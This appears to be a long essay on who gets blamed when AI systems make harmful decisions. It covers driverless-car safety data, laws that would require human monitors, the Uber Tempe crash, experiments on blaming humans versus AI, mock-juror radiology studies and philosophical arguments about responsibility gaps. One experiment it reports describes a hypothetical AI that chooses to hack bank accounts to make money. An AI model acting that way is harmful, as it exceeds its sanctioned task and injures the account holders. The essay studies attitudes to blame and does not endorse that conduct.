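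Nobody yet knows how well the cars prevent deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 35,200 deaths is about 1.1 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would be barely distinguishable from luck. A fleet that halved the death rate would need to drive roughly two billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. These estimates are rough because national death rates include freeways and country roads, so the true figures for Waymo's streets will differ.

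A regulator who waits for that proof accepts the injuries that happen in the meantime. In an earlier update, when its cars drove just over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, stopping the service for a year would have led to about 45 more such crashes if people had driven the same miles.

### When a whole fleet fails

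Because every Waymo runs the same software, one fault can endanger people near many cars, while a bad human driver endangers only those near one. A Waymo drove into floodwater in April 2026, leading the company to recall about 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage brought public scrutiny of driverless cars in the city.

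A person in the driver's seat might well have stopped before the flooded road. But fleet-wide faults would have to cause about 55 additional serious-injury crashes to cancel the benefit so far. Suppose a bad update made every car ten times as dangerous as a human driver for a week. At four million miles a week, that would cause about eight such crashes, so it would take six or seven of these weeks to cancel the benefit of 271 million miles. A worse fault is possible, and such faults are too rare for the crash record to show how likely they are.

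Waymo's data cover cars with no human driver and include estimates of how humans do on their own, but they have no results for driverless cars with a human monitor on board, which a regulator also needs to compare. A monitor might prevent some crashes by braking in time and cause others by grabbing the wheel when the car was driving correctly. We can therefore estimate the harm of keeping driverless cars off the road, but not the harm or benefit of putting a person in each of them.

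### Bills that would put a human in the vehicle

Several American legislatures have considered requiring one anyway. None of the recent measures described here has become law.

The Minneapolis city council passed rules that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. The mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed them because he considered them an indirect ban on companies like Waymo. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto on 15 October. They plan to try again.

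Colorado's bill covered commercial vehicles such as large trucks, but not cars. It would have required someone with a commercial driving licence to be on board, watch the driving and intervene if necessary. The bill passed the House by 59 votes to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 8, but the governor vetoed it on 28 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). The requirement would have expired in 2031, after the chief of the state patrol had reported on its effects on safety. This plan was sensible, but every self-driving truck in Colorado would have had a human on board, so the chief would have had to look to other states for trucks without one.

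The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* would bar driverless vehicles from carrying passengers or goods unless a human operator is physically present. FastDemocracy, under the same title, reports that the Senate bill went to a study order on 31 July 2026 and the matching House bill on 9 April. A study order usually ends a bill's progress for the session. But the governor's office also dropped a plan to legalise driverless taxis after unions objected, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

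A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override such state laws and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels. A House panel advanced it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

These bills are weak evidence that the public wants someone to blame. Supporters in Minneapolis argued that the rules would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters union campaigned for safety and jobs as well as accountability (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). Teamsters (2024) cite a 2023 poll in which nearly three quarters of California voters supported having a human operator in autonomous trucks. Some of those voters may have wanted someone to blame, but others may have wanted a person to watch for errors or to keep drivers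 employed.

If requiring a human monitor makes self-driving taxis too expensive to run, the rule works as a ban, and its harm is the injuries the cars would have prevented. Over the 21 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven in Austin, human drivers would have had between three and four serious-injury crashes, and Waymo had none. A ban in Minneapolis might lead to about as many extra crashes of this kind over the same distance, but that assumes the cars do equally well in heavy snow, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

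### How safe people say the cars must be

Many people hold driverless cars to a much higher safety standard than human drivers. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) cites two studies from 2019. Liu and colleagues found that people require automated vehicles to be multiple orders of magnitude safer than human drivers. Nees found that the public expects the cars to be significantly safer, but would feel reasonably safe in one and would allow them on public roads.

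Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so the standard would allow one crash for every hundred that human drivers have. Waymo would not meet that standard, since its record on serious injuries is about nineteen times better than that of human drivers. Over 271 million miles, Waymo had three serious-injury crashes, and a car that met the standard would have had fewer than one. A regulator who kept Waymo off the road until it met the standard would have accepted about 58 serious-injury crashes with human drivers over that distance to avoid two or three with Waymo.

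People who ask for a hundredfold improvement may want the safest possible car without meaning that a car nineteen times safer should stay off the road. They may also doubt that the cars are safe at all. In an experiment by Franklin and colleagues, the 317 participants were somewhat more likely to expect a mistake from a machine driver than from a human in the same situation.

### What the sum leaves out

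Total harm can fall while harm to some people rises. Suppose that 50,000 of the million decisions in the invented example concern patients with an unusual condition. Humans get 5% of these cases wrong, as they do for everyone else, but the AI gets 8% wrong. These patients then suffer 400 serious harms with the AI instead of 250 with humans, although the AI still causes 2,000 fewer overall. If the service kept human decision-makers for these patients and used the AI alone for everyone else, the total would fall further, from 3,000 to 2,850. The service could do this only if it could identify such patients in advance.

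The large falls in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists suggest that driverless cars also benefit people who never chose to use them. The mix of crashes changes too. Waymo's cars had 4% as many injury crashes at intersections as human drivers would have had, but about half as many rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

The calculation also assumes that every arrangement serves the same number of people, but there may be too few human reviewers to keep up. If they could approve only 950,000 of the million decisions, 50,000 patients would wait. If the delay seriously harmed one in fifty of them, that would add 1,000 serious harms, twice the 500 that sign-off already causes. Similarly, paying a monitor could raise taxi fares or keep taxis out of districts with few customers, and some people who can't drive would lose a way to get around.

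Distrust can outweigh the AI's advantage. If one patient in a hundred refused care because no human would make the decision, 10,000 people would go without. If one in twenty of them came to serious harm, that would be 500 a year, enough to cancel the AI's whole advantage over sign-off. Someone who refuses a driverless taxi can take one with a human driver and accept the usual risk, but a woman who skips her mammogram may have no other chance of finding a tumour early.

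A screening service could run a supervised trial to measure how many women would stay away if AI alone read their images. Polls can't measure this, because a woman who tells a pollster that AI makes her uncomfortable may still turn up for her appointment. The trial would randomly assign women to be invited for a reading by AI alone or by a radiologist, then compare how many in each group came. The service could also offer a human reading to those who declined the AI and count how many accepted.

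## Predicting who will be blamed and what blame does

Patients who want a blameable human may accept some avoidable harm to keep one. They get fair accountability in return only if that person could have prevented the error. It may be fair to hold a radiologist responsible for the results she signs if she has time to study each image, sees the information she needs and can overrule the AI. Without that time, information and power, her role is mainly to take the blame for errors she could do little to prevent.

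### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

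Elish opens with a more recent death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. This timeline combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* with Fortune's (2018) account of the board's preliminary findings.

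- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- At 1.3 seconds, the system registered that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to prevent erratic driving and relied on Vasquez to brake, but it had not designed the system to alert her.
- At about one second, Vasquez looked up from the direction of her phone.
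- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

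Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The prosecutor said her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

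Vasquez is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she deserved some blame. She had agreed to watch the road, and the car was still about 110 metres away when its sensors detected Herzberg, far enough for an alert driver to brake in time or at least slow down a great deal. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that makes inattention likely, and had then removed the automatic braking that might have compensated for a lapse.

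Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*), and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing. But only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, and her conviction five years later did nothing to fix the brakes. Prosecutors had a human to charge because Vasquez was in the car, but her presence had done little to protect Herzberg.

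### Why an override attracts blame

People often ask for the controls that later expose someone to blame. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people wanted machines to have a manual mode, which lets a human take control, even when the AI was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*, 97 Americans in the first experiment chose between self-driving cars that were identical except that one had an override and cost 10% more. The self-driving mode had a better safety record than human driving, took less time and caused less wear.

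In further experiments, people who read about an AI's mistakes held the human more responsible if a manual mode existed, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. Arnestad and colleagues linked this to people seeing the human as more of a cause and more readily imagining how things could have gone differently.

Many respondents to the Gallup survey wanted clinicians to be able to override AI, which is a kind of manual mode. Suppose a hospital gave one doctor the power to override 100,000 AI readings a year but no time to look at them. This evidence suggests that patients would blame her more for a missed cancer than if she had no such power, even though she would have been no more able to find it.

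In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied whom people blame when a machine hands a decision to a human shortly before something goes wrong. In one set of experiments, an AI driving a car told the human to take over before a crash. In another, an AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 was more usual. A judge adopted the recommendation, and the defendant spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver or judge) to 100 (definitely the other party).

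| Case | Other party | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen car crashes | AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| The same crashes | AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| The same crashes | Company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Bail set on an AI's advice | AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Bail set on a human expert's advice | Human expert | 65 | 46.8 |
| Bail set on an AI's advice, with an explanation of handoffs | AI | 40 | 49.4 |

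Avery calls this tendency to blame the human "fumble bias". The crashes differed in how long the driver had been in control, how hard the conditions were and how much practice she had. Participants mostly blamed the driver in every version. Blaming her seems fair when she had been driving for half an hour, but much less fair when she had only moments to react.

The bail experiment gives better evidence of a bias. All participants read that the judge was ultimately responsible, but those who read about a human adviser blamed her less than those who read about an AI, and divided the fault almost equally between her and the adviser. The statement about responsibility therefore can't by itself explain the difference. Avery found that people assigned more fault to those they thought capable of moral judgement, and they rated the AI very low on this.

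Explaining how handoffs disadvantage the recipient removed the difference. But participants were told outright that handoffs set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer they thought Avery wanted. The groups were also small, and participants rated fault on a single scale, so they could assign more to one party only by assigning less to the other.

Larger experiments have found a similar shift when the human and the AI work as equals. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 people, who considered a two-member team that made a mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicated which member had caused the mistake. Some participants read that both members were human, and others read that one was an AI.

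Participants rated a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the first experiment, their rating of their own responsibility rose from 40.8 with a human teammate to 47.8 with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less freedom to choose what it does. They had not registered their analyses in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments, for both a minor filing error and serious misconduct.

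### When people blame the AI or its maker

Other researchers have found that people blame the AI more than the human. Carro and Lagnado (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They described an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money and varied how much of the plan came from its user. Participants rated how much blame the user and the AI each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

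| Who chose to make money | Who chose to hack the accounts | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User | AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI | AI | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed whoever had chosen the illegal method. If the AI had chosen it, whether the AI had also set the goal made little difference to the blame. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI. Control explains much of the blame in these experiments, but people still judge humans more harshly for equivalent conduct.

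Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people on cases in driving, medicine and war where a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and this tendency was equally strong for humans and machines. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found both patterns in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described fatal crashes in which one driver controlled the car and a second could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both failed to brake, participants blamed the human more. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's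 *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If an AI clears an image that shows a tumour and a doctor approves the result, the case resembles the crash in which the driver and the car both fail to brake. The hospital should expect people to blame the doctor more than the AI, even if she had much less chance of seeing the tumour. If the AI had marked the tumour and the doctor had dismissed the mark, she alone would have made the mistake, and people would probably blame her even more.

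Whom people blame also depends on which parties a study mentions. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI did not change. But naming more parties doesn't always shift blame away from the human. Avery's participants still blamed the driver when the alternative was the company. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators.

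If the hospital ran the AI alone, no doctor would be there to take that blame. None of these experiments tested a missed cancer in such a service, but the most likely targets are the manufacturer and the managers who chose the system. People saw the developer as a major cause in Carro and Lagnado's experiment, and in Kneer and Christen's they gave the general more responsibility when he had sent an AI pilot. How a hospital presents the AI could also affect who is blamed. In an experiment described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people tended to blame an AI more, and its company less, when they saw its mind as more human-like, which the researcher encouraged by sometimes giving the AI a name, an age and hobbies. A hospital that wants to be answerable for its results should not give its mammography software a friendly name and a face.

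### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Blame has more serious consequences when it decides a lawsuit. In an *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who then died. Acting as jurors, participants decided whether the radiologist was liable. Each participant received one of five versions at random, which differed in what they said about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed case, and Bettelheim gives the exact figure for the version in which the AI found the bleeding.

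| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim reports that when the AI had found what the doctor missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the chest case, but leaves out the rates for comparison. In the bleed case, more than half of jurors sided with the patient even when there was no AI, so the AI's correct warning added about 17 percentage points. About 260 people read each version, so chance is very unlikely to explain that increase, although it could explain the six-point fall when the AI also missed the bleed.

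Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong. Bernstein suspects that without such data, people assume an AI gets everything right.

Knowing the AI's error rate also gives jurors a fairer basis for their verdict. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag will usually be right, but jurors in a lawsuit see only a case in which she was wrong. Without the error rate, they might conclude that she ignored a near-certain warning.

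Some of the same researchers then varied how the radiologist worked. They gave 282 mock jurors a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if she had also read it before the warning. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked in a similar order.

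Jurors can reasonably take an extra reading into account because it is a sign of care. But the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, and a hospital could add a hasty first reading mainly to protect itself in court. That reading would take time other patients need and reduce blame without necessarily finding more bleeds.

All these participants judged short descriptions of imaginary cases. Real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence, sometimes for days. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that an AI's warning increases blame than they do about how often a radiologist would lose in court.

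### Following a wrong AI and ordering needless tests

A doctor who expects blame for disagreeing with an AI has a reason to follow its advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how much following the advice might protect her. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had advised either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

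| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Americans rated the same dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had advised it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. The AI's advice raised German physicians' ratings of the unusual dose by a similar or larger amount, but the difference for the standard dose could have been due to chance. Physicians' opinions matter in Germany because its courts rely on medical experts. The American results agree with those of an earlier experiment on 2,000 US adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

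These ratings suggest that a doctor has most reason to follow wrong AI advice when the AI recommends the standard dose but her patient needs an unusual one. Rejecting that advice lowers her rating among Americans from 5.45 to 4.74. If the AI wrongly recommends an unusual dose, she gains almost nothing by following it, because Americans rated doctors who accepted and rejected such advice about equally. Fear of blame therefore threatens patients with unusual needs more than patients for whom standard care is right.

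A radiologist may find that the easiest way to protect herself is to order another test. Suppose the AI flags 500 patients' scans on which she sees no bleed, and one of those patients has one. If she orders a follow-up scan for everyone, she finds that bleed and sends 499 people for a test they did not need. She avoids a likely lawsuit, but the patients bear the anxiety and inconvenience, and somebody has to pay for the scans. Finding one bleed might be worth 499 unneeded scans, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to order them even when it isn't.

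Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the mock-jury studies, warns of this pressure, and doctors have responded by asking for legal protection. But the mock-jury experiments and Tacconelli's study measured only how people judge doctors. To measure how blame affects what doctors do, a hospital could give radiologists the same flagged scans and tell a random half that nobody would hold an honest mistake against them. If that half ordered fewer follow-up scans than the other half without missing more bleeds, fear of blame was causing needless tests.

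A doctor who protects herself by approving everything also defeats the purpose of sign-off, because the hospital pays for her time but gets no more accuracy than it would from the AI alone.

### Whether accountability improves decisions

Expecting to answer for a decision might instead make a reviewer more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. They were better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report and at rejecting its instructions when other instruments contradicted it.

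An earlier simulator study of professional pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, so it does not show that a hospital could make its staff as careful by requiring a signature.

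In a later, much longer test, Chang and colleagues (2017) followed more than 1,000 forecasters through a ten-month tournament (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). Forecasters who were held accountable made more accurate forecasts than those who were not. But the forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, if ever.

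People in these experiments expected to explain or defend their work, but none faced a lawsuit or the loss of a career. Malpractice liability is closer to the blame a doctor might face. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care where doctors faced more or less risk of being sued. Most found no association between that risk and the quality of care.

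How malpractice law works may explain the difference. Most harmed patients never sue, insurers usually pay those who win, and a case can take years. By the time a radiologist learns the outcome, she may have read tens of thousands of other images. Lawsuits also follow bad outcomes, so she learns nothing from a careless decision that happens to do no harm.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied active-duty US service members, who could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals. They found suggestive evidence that the doctors' immunity from these lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. That is what we would expect if fear of lawsuits leads to some needless treatment. But these doctors still answered to their superiors, so the result doesn't show that care would stay as good if nobody held them to account.

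Some later evidence suggests instead that liability may do some good. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that patient safety in hospitals gradually worsened in five American states that capped certain malpractice damages, compared with states that did not introduce caps. Perhaps hospitals that expect to pay for injuries invest in preventing them. If so, hospitals could remain under pressure to prevent injuries even when no doctor signs each result.

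This evidence gives the hospital more reason to make reviewers explain their decisions promptly than to rely on their fear of a lawsuit. It could test this with the old mammograms it adds to radiologists' normal work. A random half of the radiologists would regularly explain some of their decisions to a colleague, including some where they agreed with the AI, and would learn the correct answers soon afterwards. The others would sign results as usual. If the first group corrected more of the AI's errors without overruling more of its correct readings, accountability would be improving the results. If the two groups did equally well, the hospital would have no evidence that the explanations helped reviewers catch errors.

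## Judging whether it is wrong to leave nobody to blame

Suppose a hospital lets an AI read its mammograms alone. In tests on the hospital's own patients, the AI missed fewer cancers than the radiologists did, whether or not they used the AI, and raised no more false alarms. The hospital monitors the results and checks every software update. The AI clears a 52-year-old woman's mammogram. Two years later she finds a lump, and she dies of a cancer that earlier treatment would have cured. Three radiologists who know nothing about her then look at the old image, and all mark the tumour. An investigation finds no ignored warning, no skipped test and no fault that anyone could have discovered beforehand.

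Her husband asks who is to blame. If a radiologist had missed such a visible tumour, he might fairly have blamed the radiologist. Because the AI missed it, there may be nobody to blame, and the hospital has to decide whether that is a reason to stop using a system that finds cancers its radiologists would have missed.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that it can be unfair to blame either the makers or the users of a machine that learns. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and also ruled out blaming the machine. Applied to the woman's death, their combined argument runs as follows:

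1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently because of them.
2. An AI that learns from examples follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its makers nor its users can predict or control how it will read a particular image.
3. No maker or user therefore had enough control over the reading that missed this tumour.
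4. It makes no sense to blame the AI, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for the missed tumour.

The second premise fits some machines better than others. Matthias describes a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A system like that has to make mistakes to learn. If the hospital's AI stays the same between updates, the hospital can measure its error rate and knows in advance that it will miss some tumours. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic doesn't rule out a particular error and so doesn't settle who is responsible for it. That is true of this one reading, but the hospital did control the decision to accept the error rate, and it is fair to ask the hospital to defend that decision.

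The first premise may excuse too many people. Vallor and Vierkant call control and knowledge a "red herring" in this debate, because research on the mind shows that humans often lack both. A radiologist who overlooks a visible tumour usually can't say why her eyes passed over it. When we blame her anyway, we do so because she could have taken more care, for instance by looking twice or stopping when she was tired. The same test suits engineers and managers, who can be at fault without having foreseen this particular reading, but only if they left out a precaution they should have taken.

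Matthias also considered having an expert verify each of the lung-cancer detector's diagnoses and take responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" but rejected it because the system was meant for places that had no expert. That objection doesn't apply to a hospital with radiologists, but his first premise still makes it unfair to blame a radiologist who has to approve readings faster than she can check them.

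### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), starts from what people want after a harm:

1. When someone causes a harm, people look for a person who deserves punishment.
2. As machines take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the machines, or the humans behind them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. The wish to punish will then have no proper target, which is a retribution gap.

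Danaher argues that people deserve punishment for a harm only if they intended it or were reckless or grossly negligent about it; ordinary negligence is not enough. He adds that a large team usually builds such a machine, so each member's share of any fault may be far too small to match the harm. There can therefore be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap. If one tester had carelessly skipped a check, the husband could fairly blame him, but by Danaher's standard the tester might not deserve punishment for a death.

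Danaher doesn't conclude that it is wrong to use the machines. He points out that someone who supports punishment because wrongdoers deserve it has no grounds to object here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries instead that people who can't find a culprit may lose respect for the law or punish a scapegoat.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, gives some support to the fear of scapegoating. In one of its experiments, 520 people read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. Whether the AI met certain design standards significantly affected how responsible participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board, but did not significantly affect how responsible they held the nurse who operated it. A hospital that wants to avoid a scapegoat might do better with no operator than with one who has little power.

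### Looking for someone to blame

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer reply that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't predict what it would do, but she is still to blame because she should have tried to foresee and limit the danger.

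This reply probably covers many real cases, since hospitals and manufacturers do skip checks and ignore warnings, but not the woman's death. Her husband could say that a radiologist should also have looked at the image, and that would have helped her. But the hospital had tested that arrangement and found that it missed more cancers. The hospital could not have known that she would be an exception, and it isn't negligent to leave out a precaution that leads to more deaths than it prevents.

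Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say what difference the AI makes. Suppose a laboratory correctly runs a blood test with a known rate of missed cancers, and a patient dies after a false "clear" result. Nobody is to blame for that death either. By Königs's definition, there is a responsibility gap only if the machine's autonomy is what makes blame unfair, so the woman's death may simply be another blameless death. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a gap as a case where a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a radiologist would have been, the woman's death counts as a gap. Under either definition, her husband has nobody to blame.

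Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). As Danaher summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human, and if we can't, the demand for someone to blame was unfounded, so there is still no gap. If responsibility for the woman's death can't be traced to a human, then, Tigard agrees that nobody is to blame for it and denies only that anything is missing.

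Tigard also suggests that it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways. The hospital can retrain the AI, restrict it or stop using it, much as it might respond to an unreliable employee. But retraining a machine won't give her husband the recognition that many harmed patients want.

The hospital itself is a more promising candidate, since an organisation can be at fault even when none of its members is. Suppose the imaging department knew that a new machine produced darker images and the IT department knew that the AI did worse on dark images, but the hospital had no procedure for connecting the two facts. Everyone would have done their job, but the hospital would still have failed its patients. The philosopher Christian List would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

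In the woman's case, though, the procedures were sound, so the hospital could only be at fault for choosing the AI. According to Danaher, Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for it. We reason this way about a drunk driver, who may have had no control of the car when it crashed but chose to drink and drive. Unlike the hospital's choice, however, the driver's choice was wrong. The hospital is responsible for choosing the AI and owes the husband its reasons. If those reasons are good, he has no grounds to blame the hospital, even though he has reason to grieve.

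### Blameless deaths without AI

Some deaths are nobody's fault even when no AI is involved. A patient may have an unforeseeable reaction to a properly tested drug, and the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example kills a child despite driving carefully. We require working brakes and driving tests, but we allow lorries even though some of the deaths they cause will be nobody's fault. Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. In such cases, he says, society shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

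Using AI alone could still raise the share of deaths for which nobody is to blame. Suppose 100 patients die because radiologists miss their cancers, in 20 cases through carelessness. With AI alone, 80 die from missed cancers, two of them because an engineer or manager was careless.

| Fatal misses | Radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was careless | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody was careless | 80 | 78 |
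| Total | 100 | 80 |

The share of deaths with nobody to blame rises from 80% to 97.5%, but the number of such deaths falls slightly. Nearly all the people saved would otherwise have died because someone was careless. Anyone who objects to the AI because of the higher share would have to prefer the service in which 20 more people die.

With other numbers, blameless deaths could increase while total deaths fall. If the AI fatally missed 90 cancers, two of them through carelessness, there would be 88 blameless deaths instead of 80. The objection would then have some factual basis, but anyone making it would have to explain why a death with nobody to blame is so much worse than a death from carelessness that we should accept 18 more careless deaths to avoid eight blameless ones.

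### Whether a lack of blame does harm

One practical fear is that engineers and hospitals will stop taking care if nobody can blame them. Königs answers that nobody is to blame only when everyone has taken care. A careless engineer is still to blame, so engineers have a reason to be careful. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame for it.

His answer is sound, provided other people can tell who was careless. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which someone uses a technology to obscure their own responsibility and keep others from demanding an account. In one of their examples, which Danaher discusses, Facebook denied responsibility for antisemitic advertisements on its platform by pointing to how complex its algorithms were, although it controlled them and profited from the advertisements.

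A careless hospital and a careful one could both tell the husband that nobody could have foreseen the AI's mistake. He can tell them apart only if an independent investigator examines the tests, the warnings and the record of updates. If the hospital keeps no such records, or the manufacturer refuses to share them, the husband has good reason to reject the claim that nobody was at fault. This is a serious objection to using AI alone in a hospital that can't be investigated properly. But a radiologist's signature wouldn't remove the objection, because the investigator would still need the records to learn why the AI had failed.

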